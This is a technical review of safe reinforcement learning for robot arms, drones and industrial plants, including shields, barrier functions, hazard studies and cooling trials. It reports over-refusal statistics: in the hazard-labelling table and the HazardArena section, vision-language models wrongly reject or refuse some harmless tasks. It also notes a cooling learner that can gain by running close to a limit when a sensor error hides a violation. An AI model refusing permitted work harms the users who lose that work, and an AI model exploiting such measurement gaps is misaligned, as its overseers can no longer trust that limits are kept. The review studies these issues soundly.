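A false smoothness assumption has similar effects. Suppose the vehicle's engineer assumes that the slope of the hilly ground changes by at most 3 degrees per metre. After measuring a slope of 10 degrees, the vehicle classifies everything within 5 metres as safe, because the slope there should be at most 25 degrees. If there is a ledge 2 metres away, the vehicle will tip over. A Gaussian process can lead to the same mistake, because its error margins will be too small if its settings assume that the ground is smoother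 than it is.

An engineer can guard against such mistakes by assuming less similarity, but the learner may then be unable to extend its safe set. If the engineer sets the distance between the practice rope and the real one to more than τ/4, ASE finds no counterpart for the first step onto the real rope, so it labels that step unsafe and the walker never crosses.

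## Robots: arms, drones and machines near people

Few researchers let a robot learn a difficult task from scratch on real hardware, even with a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains why this is impractical. The paper's simulated arm learned for 2 million steps, in runs of at most 500. At 30 steps per second, a real arm would need almost 19 hours of movement, and somebody would have to put everything back in its starting position at least 4,000 times. Random exploration can also strain the motors. Most robots therefore learn in a simulator or from human demonstrations, and the shield guards against unsafe actions when the finished policy moves to the real machine.

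### Learning on a real drone

In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) trained a controller while it flew a small drone, a Crazyflie quadrotor, through a model canyon in their laboratory. Air from the rotors bounced off the walls and disturbed the drone most at the narrow end, where it had the least room.

For each proposed action, the shield calculates all the states the drone could reach over the next few steps, using a simplified model and bounds on the disturbances. The action is unsafe if the drone would touch a wall in any of these states, or if it might be unable to return from one of them to its current state. If the action is unsafe, a conventional controller takes over for that step. The drone makes 50 steps per second, and a computer on the ground does the calculations.

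Wide disturbance bounds lead to many false alarms, so Hadjiloizou and colleagues compared fixed worst-case bounds with bounds that the drone learned in flight. A regression model used recent states, actions and disturbances to predict the average disturbance over the next few steps and its standard deviation. The shield then allowed for three standard deviations on either side of the average. In the narrow part of the canyon, it accepted about 25 per cent of the learner's actions with the fixed bounds and 63 per cent with the learned ones. These figures are averages over the places the drone visited in five flights with each type of bound.

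The learned bounds clearly made the shield less restrictive, but some of the newly accepted actions could be unsafe, and the researchers give no collision count that would help to check this. If the disturbances follow a normal distribution, as the method assumes, each one exceeds its bounds in 0.27 per cent of steps, or about once every seven seconds. This need not cause a crash, but the safety calculation does not cover it. The calculation also does not cover a person suddenly pushing the drone, as the researchers point out. They designed the fallback controller for a drone without disturbances, and the shield executes that controller's actions without checking them.

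The learner also had an unusual goal, which was to imitate the fallback controller instead of seeking a reward. Its training minimised the difference between their actions. It skipped training whenever the shield replaced its action, so false alarms deprived it of data where flying was hardest. A learner that seeks reward might find gaps in the learned bounds, and this experiment cannot rule that out.

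### Building constraints into the action space

Liu and colleagues use ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold"), which changes the meaning of the policy's output so that every possible output respects the constraints, at least locally. Ray masking also does this, but it needs the set of allowed actions, whereas ATACOM works directly with the constraint equations.

Suppose a robot's hand is at distance d from a wall and must not touch it. ATACOM adds an auxiliary variable μ and turns the constraint into an equation, such as

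d = e^(βμ), with some constant β > 0.

The pairs (d, μ) that satisfy this equation form a curve, and d is positive everywhere on it. As long as the hand moves along the curve, it can't reach the wall. The policy therefore requests a speed α, and the program projects the request onto the direction of the curve. For this equation, the result is

actual speed = α (βd)² / (1 + (βd)²).

With β = 10 per metre, the hand moves at 99 per cent of the requested speed when it is 1 metre from the wall, 50 per cent at 10 centimetres, and 1 per cent at 1 centimetre. Liu and colleagues replaced this equation with one that leaves the speed unchanged until the robot gets close to a limit.

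The method was tested on TIAGo++, a mobile robot with arms. Reaching into a shelf involved 34 constraints, including joint limits and the distance from each of nine points on the arm to the shelf. A neural network estimated these distances, and an engineer set the minimum for each point. In another task, the robot had to deliver a cup of water to a table where a person was moving about. The program also used the person's measured speed to calculate how the arm had to move out of the way.

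The robot learned both tasks in a simulator with ATACOM switched on. While learning to deliver the cup, it had about nine collisions in 2 million steps. Liu and colleagues then transferred the policies to the real robot and ran 25 trials of each task, with ATACOM still on. The robot reached the objects on the shelf in 90 per cent of attempts. It delivered the cup in 96 per cent of trials, although the person had been told to ignore the robot and look at a phone. It had no collisions in either task. Liu and colleagues didn't test a policy without ATACOM on the real robot, so we can't tell from these trials how much the constraints reduced performance.

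The collisions in training are to be expected, because the guarantee requires continuous control and a computer acts in steps. ATACOM's developers illustrate this in Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) with a point moving on a sphere. Any straight step along the surface takes the point slightly off it. If the radius is one metre, a 10-centimetre step ends 5 millimetres outside the surface, and a 5-centimetre step just over 1 millimetre. Faster control shortens the steps and so reduces the error, and ATACOM adds a correction that pulls the robot back.

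Delayed dangers are a more serious limitation. The developers give the example of prey that can avoid each predator at every step and still end up surrounded. Two people who approach a robot arm from opposite sides could trap it in the same way. ATACOM also needs accurate data on where everyone is. In these trials, the data came from a motion-capture system, which few workplaces have.

### Stopping before a person arrives

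In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) account for delayed dangers by requiring that the arm can always stop in time. A movement is unsafe if the arm could still be moving when a person comes within its reach. Touching an arm that has already stopped counts as safe.

This rule is a form of *speed and separation monitoring*, which Thumm and Althoff take from a 2021 text of ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots. They also assume that people move no faster than 2 metres per second, a figure from the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, which covers how quickly parts of the body can approach a machine. An engineer installing such a robot would have to check both against the editions in force.

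The policy picks a new target for the joints every 200 milliseconds. The shield checks the movement every 4 milliseconds, and each check takes about half a millisecond:

1. Plan the next short piece of the movement, followed by an emergency stop.
2. Calculate all the space the person could occupy until the arm has stopped.
3. Execute the piece if the arm stays clear of that space. Otherwise, carry out the emergency stop from the previous check.

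The arm always has a verified stop available because it starts at rest and only moves on once the shield has verified the next stop.

Hard braking makes this rule much less restrictive. In normal operation, the simulated arm brakes gently and needs about 1.1 seconds to stop from its top speed of 2 radians per second. A person could move 2.3 metres in that time. With the harder braking allowed in an emergency, the arm stops in about 0.23 seconds, and a person could move 45 centimetres in that time.

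Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in a simulator, using a recording of a person walking up to a table and working there. When the arm's targets were random, an unshielded learner had a dangerous collision in about 20 per cent of its runs, and the shielded learner had none. Both eventually reached about 65 per cent of their targets, though the unshielded one learned slightly faster. When the shielded learner failed, it was usually because the person was blocking the target.

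The shield helped more when the person stood on the shortest route. The unshielded learner collided in almost every run during the first half of training. Since a collision ended the run, it never learned to reach the target. The shielded learner could keep going and found a way around the person.

These results support the method, but the test used only one recorded movement and no real robot arm. The guarantee also assumes that the robot arm follows its planned path exactly and that the sensors locate the person within a known error. A worker who stumbles and throws out a hand might exceed 2 metres per second, and the robot arm could then still be moving on contact.

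### A shield for arms that already have a policy

To keep an arm from hitting stationary objects, *X-Safe* offers a shield that an engineer can add to a finished policy without retraining it. A movement is unsafe if it takes the joints to a position where the arm touches itself or an object. The labels come from a *collision checker*, a function in an ordinary robot simulator with models of the arm and its surroundings.

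A collision checker can test one joint position at a time, but it cannot list all the safe ones. The shield therefore estimates the safe region by sampling:

1. Start with a box that contains all the joint positions the arm could move to in one step.
2. Draw 1,024 random positions from the region, add a few around the current and proposed positions, and check each for collisions.
3. If too many of them collide, cut off the colliding parts with flat boundaries and go back to step 2, for up to 12 rounds.
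4. Use ray masking to shorten the proposed movement so that it ends inside the remaining region.

This region is a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides. If it still fails the test after 12 rounds, a fallback controller moves the arm towards the middle of the region, away from the obstacles.

The researchers first simulated a Franka Panda arm that had to move a can from a cluttered bin to another bin. They compared their shield with RAIL, an earlier method that plans with a simplified model of the arm.

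| Method | Successful runs | Steps in collision | Average length of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without a shield | 73.3 per cent | 31.3 per cent | 911 steps |
| RAIL | 53.2 per cent | 0.8 per cent | 1,245 steps |
| *X-Safe* | 66.4 per cent | 0.04 per cent | 1,057 steps |

The new shield reduced the success rate by 7 percentage points and RAIL by 20, which supports the claim of less than half the performance loss, at least for this task. Collisions still occurred. Over 200 runs of this length, 0.04 per cent is about 85 steps. (The paper's text gives 0.02 per cent, which would be about 42.)

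The shield corrected 54 per cent of the steps, compared with 22.5 per cent for RAIL, because ray masking also shortens harmless movements near an obstacle. The fallback controller acted in only 4 per cent of the steps, but when the researchers replaced it with one that simply stopped, the arm got stuck near obstacles and the success rate fell from 66 to 44 per cent.

The hardware test used a different arm, the xArm7, with a policy trained on 100 human demonstrations. The arm had to put an object into a bin, with an obstacle in the way that was absent during training. Without the shield, it succeeded in 13 of 25 runs but hit something in every one. With the shield, it succeeded in 11 of 25 and hit nothing. The success rates are too close to tell apart with so few runs, but the shield clearly slowed the arm, raising the average time of successful runs from 54 to 97 seconds. Most of the failures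 were loops in which the policy moved the arm towards the obstacle and the fallback controller moved it back.

As an extra safety margin, the real arm switched to the fallback controller whenever an action came too close to the edge of the region. In another 20 runs, a camera estimated the obstacle's position, and there were again no collisions. This is promising, but 25 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 11 per cent.

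*X-Safe* does not state how long a check takes. The check uses a sampling method from *Faster Algorithms for Growing Collision-Free Convex Polytopes in Robot Configuration Space* (Werner, Cohn and colleagues, 2024). In that paper's tests, the method took 0.07 to 0.8 seconds to find a collision-free region for a single arm among shelves or bins, depending on the required precision. *X-Safe*'s shield should be faster because it searches a much smaller region and uses a graphics processor.

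### What the sampling guarantees

The formal guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 99.5 per cent, no more than 2 per cent of the region's volume is in collision. This applies to the region as a whole, not to the movement the arm makes. If that bound held and the policy picked its movements uniformly at random from the region, each movement would have at most a 2 per cent chance of a collision.

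But a policy that reaches for a can is meant to move towards an object. If the colliding 2 per cent lies next to the can, the policy could choose from it every time. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee assumes an even choice, which they consider reasonable because the arm makes only one movement per region and they observed a collision rate far below 2 per cent. The extra samples around the proposed movement probably help too, though the theorem does not account for them.

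Even with a uniform choice, the bound is weak for a whole run. An arm with a 2 per cent chance of a collision at each step would almost certainly collide within 1,057 steps. The confidence also falls with every new region. After 200 steps, the bound on the probability that at least one region was worse than 2 per cent reaches 100 per cent, which makes it uninformative. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the low collision rate measured in the experiments.

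The published settings also fail to meet the theorem's own condition. It requires the number of samples M to be at least

M ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / (ετ²),

where δ = 0.005 is the permitted chance of error, ε = 0.02 the permitted share in collision and τ = 0.5 a setting that makes the test stricter. This comes to 2,120 samples, but the shield uses 1,024. (With a base-10 logarithm the formula would give 921, but the proof by Werner and colleagues requires the natural one.) With 1,024 samples, the same formula guarantees only that the chance of error is at most 7.7 per cent, not 0.5 per cent.

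The real shortfall is smaller because the formula is cautious. In the test that Werner and colleagues describe, a region passes with these settings if at most 10 of the 1,024 samples (1 per cent) collide. If 2 per cent of the region is in collision, the exact chance of passing is 0.8 per cent. That is still above 0.5 per cent, and it covers only one test, while the shield may run up to 12 per region. To allow for repeated tests, the algorithm requires more certainty in each round, which raises the number of samples needed to 2,319 in the first round and 4,307 in the twelfth. An engineer who wants the stated guarantee should therefore draw about four times as many samples, if the arm's computer is fast enough.

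### Hazards that geometry does not show

A collision checker would let a robot arm carry a full cup of coffee over a laptop, because nothing collides. *X-Safe* leaves hazards such as spilled liquid to future work, because its method needs a function that can detect them quickly.

These hazards matter more as robots take on more varied tasks. A *vision-language-action* model is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's movements. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that researchers have started to place control barrier functions between such models and the robot, some to prevent collisions and others to prevent hazards that depend on what the objects are.

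Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, use a language model to supply the labels. Their program builds a three-dimensional map from camera images and names each object in it. It then asks the language model where the object in the robot's hand must not go relative to each of the other objects, near which objects the robot should move cautiously, and whether the held object has to stay upright. For a cup of water and a laptop, the answers are "above", "caution" and "constrained rotation", but a dry sponge may pass over the same laptop.

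The program converts "above" into a column of forbidden space over the laptop, and a barrier function keeps the robot's hand out of it. The researchers demonstrated this on a real arm in a kitchen, under both remote human control and trained policies. The barrier function's mathematical guarantee covers only the columns the program has created. If the program mistakes the laptop for a book, or the language model does not flag the hazard, there is no column to stop the robot from carrying the coffee over the laptop.

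*Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this kind of labelling goes wrong. A vision-language model receives an image of the scene and the instruction. The model can reject the task, for example if it involves a metal cup and a microwave. Otherwise it lists pairs of objects and the positions to avoid, and the program steers the arm around the corresponding space.

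They compared a plain written prompt with a set of predefined functions the model must choose from, such as one for "avoid above". Costs are relative to GPT-4o.

| Model | Cost | Missed hazards, prompt | Missed hazards, functions | Wrongly rejected tasks, prompt | Wrongly rejected tasks, functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 25.0% | 7.5% | 79.8% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 73.9% | 60.3% | 25.6% | 9.3% |
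| Gemini ER 2 | 1.1 | 13.2% | 41.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6 | 27.0% | 23.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.7 | 0.7% | 23.6% | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 | 4.4 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10.7 | 6.3% | 10.8% | 0% | 1.6% |

Sosa Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the functions help most models. The functions did reduce wrong rejections where these were common, but four of the seven models missed more hazards with the functions than with the prompt. For their robot experiments, the researchers chose GPT-4o with the functions because it was cheap and did fairly well, though it missed 7.5 per cent of the hazards.

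The program also takes only one image, before the arm starts to move. If somebody puts a laptop on the table after that, the laptop has no label.

*HazardArena* (2026) tests a simpler shield, in which a vision-language model either allows or refuses the policy's action. Given an image and a text description, a small model caught 86.7 per cent of the hazards and refused 15 per cent of the harmless actions. A larger model from the same family caught 83.3 per cent of the hazards. Without the image, the small model caught every hazard but refused 30 per cent of the harmless actions. The text includes the task name and the planned interaction, which may make hazards easier to recognise than they would be for a robot with only its camera and an instruction.

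False alarms this frequent would be a nuisance in a home where most tasks are harmless, and the owner might soon switch the model off. If 10 out of 1,000 tasks were dangerous, the small model, given an image and text, would catch about nine of them and miss one, but it would also refuse almost 150 harmless tasks.

A person can also supply the label. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), the user names the objects that the robot must avoid, such as a wine bottle on the table where it is working. The robot does not have to judge what is dangerous, but it still has to recognise the bottle. This works well for a few known hazards, but the user has to think of each one before the robot starts.

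## Industrial control: turbines, engines, cooling, power and chemical plants

Most industrial plants have safeguards and data that a robot arm in an unfamiliar kitchen lacks. Before a plant starts up, engineers write down the pressure, temperature and speed limits that its controller must respect. Alarms warn the operators when a measurement approaches a limit. If it crosses the limit, an *interlock*, a separate circuit or program, forces equipment into a safe state regardless of the controller's commands. For example, it may close the fuel valve when a flame goes out. A plant usually also has records of past operation and a conventional controller that can serve as a fallback.

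Interlocks act late and often stop production, so they cannot replace unsafe labels. A learner that relied on interlocks instead might shut down the plant several times a day. Training on the labels should keep the plant far enough inside its limits that the interlocks rarely have to act.

### From a hazard study to labels

Engineers use a *hazard study* to look for dangers in a plant. In a common version called HAZOP, a team goes through the plant section by section and combines each quantity, such as flow or pressure, with words like "more", "less", "none" and "reverse". For each deviation, the team records possible causes, consequences and safeguards.

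Suppose gas flows into a tank through a valve, and an interlock shuts down the plant above 9 bar. Under "more pressure", the team notes that a blocked outlet could let the pressure rise while the valve is open. An engineer needs three numbers to turn this note into a label. The pressure can rise by at most 0.6 bar per minute, the controller decides once a minute, and the valve takes up to a minute to close. If the controller opens the valve, the pressure can rise by 1.2 bar before the next decision takes full effect. Opening the valve is safe up to 7.8 bar, so the engineer labels it safe at 5 bar and unsafe at 8 bar. The same limit applies to leaving the valve open. Unless a sensor can confirm that the outlet is clear, the engineer has to assume that it is always blocked.

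Hazard studies usually consider one deviation at a time, so they can miss combinations, such as a blocked outlet and a pressure sensor that reads too low. They also go out of date when somebody replaces a pump. They may miss harmful actions that a learner might try, because the study team mainly considers what operators and existing controllers might do. For example, no operator would open and close a valve every minute all night, so the study may not mention that this wears out the valve.

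### Gas turbines that hum

At high output, the combustion chamber of a gas turbine can start to hum, and strong humming damages the turbine. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how a learner could explore such a machine without damaging it. They start with four definitions:

- A transition is *fatal* if its reward is below a threshold τ.
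- A state is *supercritical* if no policy can rule out a fatal transition later. This is an unrecoverable state.
- A state is *critical* if it is not supercritical, but at least one of its actions could cause a fatal transition or lead to a supercritical state.
- All other states are *safe*.

Their test was a simplified simulation with two state variables, the fuel supply f and the humming h. At each step, the controller can raise f by 0.05, lower it by 0.05 or leave it unchanged. The next humming h′ and the reward r depend on the new fuel supply f′:

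h′ = max(2f′h, f′/5)

r = 4f′² − ((h′ − f′/5)/5)²

More fuel means more power and a higher reward, but above f = 0.5 the humming grows at every step. The threshold τ is −1.

Suppose the turbine has reached a fuel supply of f = 0.95 and a humming level of h = 1, for which it earned a high reward of about 3.6. The controller lowers the fuel as fast as it can. The humming still rises to 1.8, 3.1, 4.9, 7.3 and 10.3, and the fifth step is fatal, with a reward of about −2.2. No other sequence of actions would have prevented a fatal step, so the state was supercritical. At this fuel supply, the controller can recover only if the humming is below about 0.4, although a transition to the same fuel supply is not fatal in itself until the humming reaches almost 11.

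To catch such delayed dangers, Hans and colleagues use a safety function that estimates the lowest reward the turbine will receive if it executes an action and then follows a backup policy. In the example, lowering the fuel brings a reward of 3.1 at the first step, but the lowest reward on the way down is −11.3. The safety function should therefore reject the action. (In this state it should reject the other two as well.)

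The learner estimates these lowest rewards from its own experience. Each time it tries an action and returns with the backup policy, it stores the lowest reward it received. To predict the lowest reward for a new state-action pair, it fits a quadratic formula to the stored values of similar pairs. Siemens' *Method for the computer-assisted exploration of states of a technical system*, a patent on the same approach, specifies the ten nearest pairs by default. A learner that has never caused damage has no examples below −1, so the formula has to predict dangerous values from harmless ones. Hans and colleagues list the size of the formula's errors as an open question.

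The backup policy brings the turbine back to familiar states. At an existing plant, this can be the controller already in use, provided it is safe. In one experiment, the researchers supplied a simple rule that raises the fuel when f is at most 0.4 and lowers it otherwise. In another, the learner derived a backup policy from 324 recorded steps by a teacher. It used a version of Q-learning's recursive equation that maximises the lowest future reward instead of the sum:

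Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min[r, max Q(s′, a′)].

Exploration proceeds in levels. The starting state has level 0, and a new state reached by trying an action is one level higher than the state before it. New states that the turbine passes through under the backup policy get the same level as the state before them. The learner tries every action that the safety function accepts in the states at one level before moving to the next, so it moves away from familiar states only gradually.

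In both experiments, the learner explored most of the safe region without a fatal transition. A standard learning algorithm used the data from each experiment to find a policy with an average reward of 1.166, the same as the optimal policy. The learned backup policy reduced the humming more slowly than the supplied rule, so returning from an unfamiliar state produced lower rewards. As a result, the safety function rejected more actions and the learner explored a smaller area. A poor backup policy can therefore cause false alarms even when it causes no damage.

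According to the Siemens patent, exploration took about 52,000 steps with the supplied rule and 98,000 with the learned one. At one step per minute, these would take about 36 and 68 days of turbine operation. The patent covers real turbines, but its results come from the same simulation, which has only two variables and no randomness.

Defining damage by the reward is also questionable. With no fuel, humming above 5 is fatal, but at f = 0.95 the limit is almost 11, because the reward for extra power offsets the penalty for humming. Producing more electricity would not make a real combustion chamber able to withstand more vibration. Plants often have a written limit on vibration, and a label based on that limit would avoid the problem.

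### Choosing measurements on an engine

Engineers developing an engine may need to model how its exhaust temperature depends on speed, load and ignition timing. Measurements on a test bench take time, and some settings could damage the engine. *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues, 2015) addresses this by combining a model of the measured quantity with a classifier that predicts which settings are unsafe.

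Among the settings that look safe, their method favours the measurement that would provide the most information. It measures uncertainty by *differential entropy*, which for a single Gaussian prediction with standard deviation σ is ½ ln(2πeσ²). This grows with σ, so the most informative single measurement is at the setting where the model's prediction is least certain.

For example, suppose the engineer requires a 95 per cent probability that a setting is safe. The first candidate has an uncertainty of 12 degrees and an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the second 8 degrees and 99 per cent, and the third 3 degrees and 99.9 per cent. The program should choose the second. Testing it would also help to show whether settings close to the first are safe.

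Schreiter and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability of failure. They designed their method with combustion engines and gas turbines in mind, but their paper tests it by balancing an inverted pendulum. Using it on an engine would also require checking the path between settings, because an engine can overheat while moving from one safe setting to another.

### Cooling two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes how a team from DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane tested a learner on the working chillers, pumps and cooling towers of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the learner recommended twelve settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. Conventional controllers then adjusted the equipment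 to meet these *set-points*.

The learner had to respect 59 limits on the set-points and 24 limits on measurements, such as the temperature of the chilled water. It selected each action in four steps:

1. Generate combinations of set-points that respect all 59 limits. This reduces about 10 million combinations to about 100,000.
2. For each remaining combination, have ten neural networks predict the energy use and the highest or lowest value of each limited measurement over the next 15 minutes.
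3. Remove every combination for which the average prediction comes within one standard deviation of a limit or exceeds it.
4. Usually choose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement between the networks. In 5 per cent of the steps, try a promising combination on which they disagree.

The first step can guarantee that no set-point breaks a limit, because the program knows the set-points before it sends them. The third step depends on predictions, which can be wrong. Luo and colleagues accepted occasional small violations of the limits on measurements, so these labels offer much weaker protection.

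Some effects appeared too late for the 15-minute predictions to capture. To limit wear, a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so before switching one off, the learner would have had to predict whether the remaining chillers could provide enough cooling for that long. The researchers instead wrote rules for the number of chillers to run and let the learner choose the other settings.

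The building-management system checked each of the learner's commands and could change it. The learner could take control only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the existing rules if the learner violated a limit by too much or found no permitted action. The researchers and Trane could switch the learner off at any time, and Trane then had to flip the switch again to resume the trial.

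The learner used about 9 per cent less energy than the existing rules at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. Each trial lasted three months, with the learner and the existing rules in control on alternate days. The researchers left out the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learner kept measurements within their limits about as often as the existing rules did.

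This is a strong comparison, especially since the team had tuned the existing rules before the trials. But the savings were greater in cool weather and at low loads, and both trials took place as the seasons changed, so savings over a full year could be smaller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

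### What the building managers had to write down

Luo and colleagues created the list of 83 limits during the project, working with Trane and the building managers, and had to correct it several times during the trials. The managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but struggled to describe all the unacceptable ones in advance.

Some limits contradicted each other and left the learner without any permitted action. Others were too strict, and the researchers found several of these by comparing the learner's permitted actions with those of the existing rule-based controller, which sometimes took actions that the learner would have selected if allowed. Other plants could use the same test. If a label forbids something that the existing controller has done for years without harm, the label may be a false alarm. The test cannot find missed hazards, because the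 existing controller may never have tried the dangerous actions.

Many settings stayed the same under the plant's existing rules, so networks trained on those records often predicted energy use from the other measurements instead of the settings. Such a model cannot be used to distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones, even if its average error is small. Luo and colleagues eventually trained the networks only on data collected while the learner controlled the plant, although they had about ten times as much data from the existing rules. Before using a new model, they also tested whether its predictions changed sensibly when they altered one setting, such as the number of chillers.

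Faulty sensors caused a subtler problem. A chiller's sensor once read 2 degrees Fahrenheit higher than the sensor in the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 degrees (about 7 degrees Celsius). The learner set the chiller to 47 degrees so that the main sensor would read 45. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which is right if the main sensor was correct. If that sensor had been reading 2 degrees too low, the water would have been too warm. A learner that saves energy by operating close to a limit can save more when a sensor error hides a violation.

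### Data centres

Luo and colleagues adapted an algorithm that they say is similar to the one used to cool Google's data centres. The economics survey, however, counts Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning only if a public primary source establishes that the controller uses it.

More recent papers also describe learned cooling control in working data centres. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhan and others that reported energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent in a production data centre. The system used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from existing records instead of trying actions on the machine. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) lists smaller savings for a learning controller at a tropical facility, 5.5 per cent at part load and 3 per cent at full load. It concludes that deep reinforcement learning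 in production-scale data centres is still at an early stage.

Published results often mix such trials with simulations. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a method that first imitates an existing controller and then corrects unsafe actions before execution. The paper reports far fewer temperature violations than when using penalties in the reward, and substantial energy savings, but does not specify whether these results come from a live data centre.

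*LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes moving a learner to a real plant in stages. Engineers would first develop the learner and its safety checks in the simulator, then test them on a physical rig. Next, the learner would run in *shadow mode*, where it receives live measurements and calculates actions while the existing controller remains in charge. It would take control of parts of the plant only after these stages. Shadow mode is a safe way to find false alarms and program errors, but it cannot show what effects the learner's actions would have had, because the plant never carries them out.

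### Heat and electricity

In *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions*, Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues (2022) simulated a site with a boiler, a heat pump, a combined heat and power unit, a heat store and a battery. The learner set each device's output every 15 minutes. A state-action pair was unsafe if the predicted heat production differed from demand by more than 15 per cent.

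The researchers compared two ways of handling an unsafe action. SafeFallback replaces it with the output of a simple rule that uses the combined heat and power unit first and the boiler for the rest. GiveSafe penalises the action and lets the learner choose again until an action passes the safety check. GiveSafe needs no fallback controller, but a real plant would have to limit the number of attempts. The researchers also tested OptLayer, an existing projection method.

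The score in the table combines energy costs with the mismatch between heat production and demand, and lower scores are better. Each figure is an average of five runs.

| Method | Score before learning | Score after learning | Heat mismatch before | Heat mismatch after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety check | 14.22 | 5.04 | 146% | 21% |
| SafeFallback | 5.33 | 4.90 | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| GiveSafe | 6.09 | 5.14 | 15.0% | 10.0% |
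| OptLayer | 6.48 | 4.85 | 15.6% | 10.4% |

SafeFallback had the best score before learning because its rule already ran the site quite well. The unchecked learner needed almost two and a half years of simulated operation to reach that level. Fifteen years of training improved SafeFallback's score by only 8 per cent, and the heat mismatch rose from 7.0 to 10.1 per cent because using more of the permitted tolerance improved the score.

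Ceusters and colleagues claim hard safety guarantees, but their safety check relies on models trained on past data to predict heat production. These models had average errors of 0.3 to 1.4 per cent of each device's range, and an unusually large error could let an unsafe action through. The researchers acknowledge that the check depends on accurate constraints and suggest a stricter tolerance to compensate for errors.

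Some of the same researchers later tested a learner on four reproductions of household electrical systems with real batteries and solar panels (Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024, *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*). Electric heaters imitated the electricity demand of the household and a charging car. The learner trained during operation with a safety layer that combined projection and a fallback controller.

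Electricity cost 25.5 per cent more with the learner than with simple rules, a decision tree or model predictive control. The costs of those three methods differed by only 0.6 per cent. The learner also drew 593.9 watt-hours beyond the grid limit, compared with 27.1 for the decision tree. Ruddick and colleagues conclude that the safety layer allows safe training if the constraints are accurate, but that it remains prone to errors. The learner was still in training, so its costs might have fallen later. But a household would have little reason to pay for that training when simple rules already work as well as the more advanced methods.

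### Keeping a power grid stable

When electricity demand exceeds supply, the grid frequency falls, and large deviations can lead to blackouts. In *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, Tabas and Zhang (2021) trained a controller for fast-responding equipment such as batteries and wind turbines. The controller had to limit the generators' deviations in frequency and rotor angle, however demand varied within fixed bounds.

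The method first computes a control invariant set together with a simple linear controller that keeps the grid inside it. An action is allowed if the next state stays in this set under every permitted disturbance. The learner's output then selects an action relative to the linear controller's. An output of 0 gives the linear controller's own action, and 1 or −1 gives the edge of the allowed range in that direction.

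For example, if the linear controller would set a battery to 0.2 and the allowed range is −0.1 to 0.4, an output of 0.5 moves the setting halfway from 0.2 to the upper edge, to 0.3. An output of −0.5 moves it halfway to the lower edge, to 0.05. With several controls, the method follows a ray through the allowed set, much like the ray mask. It needs no optimisation during operation, which helps because the controller acts every 0.05 seconds.

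Tabas and Zhang tested this on a small simulated grid with three generators, three controllable devices and three varying loads. The learner had lower operating costs than the linear controller, and the rotor angles always stayed within their limit of 0.1 radians. A learner trained with penalties exceeded the limit at first and later seemed to have learned to stay within it. But it exceeded the limit again in a test after training, which included disturbances that its safe runs late in training had not covered.

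If a power line fails, the connections between generators change, and the precomputed set may no longer be valid. Tabas and Zhang leave such changes to future work.

### A chemical plant and a new European rule

In 2022, the Japanese control-systems company Yokogawa and the chemical manufacturer JSR announced that a reinforcement learning system had controlled part of a chemical plant for 35 days. In 2023, Yokogawa announced that the plant had adopted the system for regular use. These are company claims. If the days were independent, 35 days without an accident would still be compatible with an accident risk of up to 8 per cent per day.

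The European Union's Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The same requirement covers systems with this kind of evolving behaviour that are built into a machine and perform a safety function.

A fixed shield around a learner does not seem to fall into this category, because its labels do not change during operation and the learner performs no safety function if the shield alone can prevent every dangerous action. The shield would still be a safety component subject to the ordinary requirements. A safety critic that continues to learn while it decides which actions to block fits the category much better. A critic trained once and then frozen is a less clear case, because machine learning produced its behaviour but no longer changes it.
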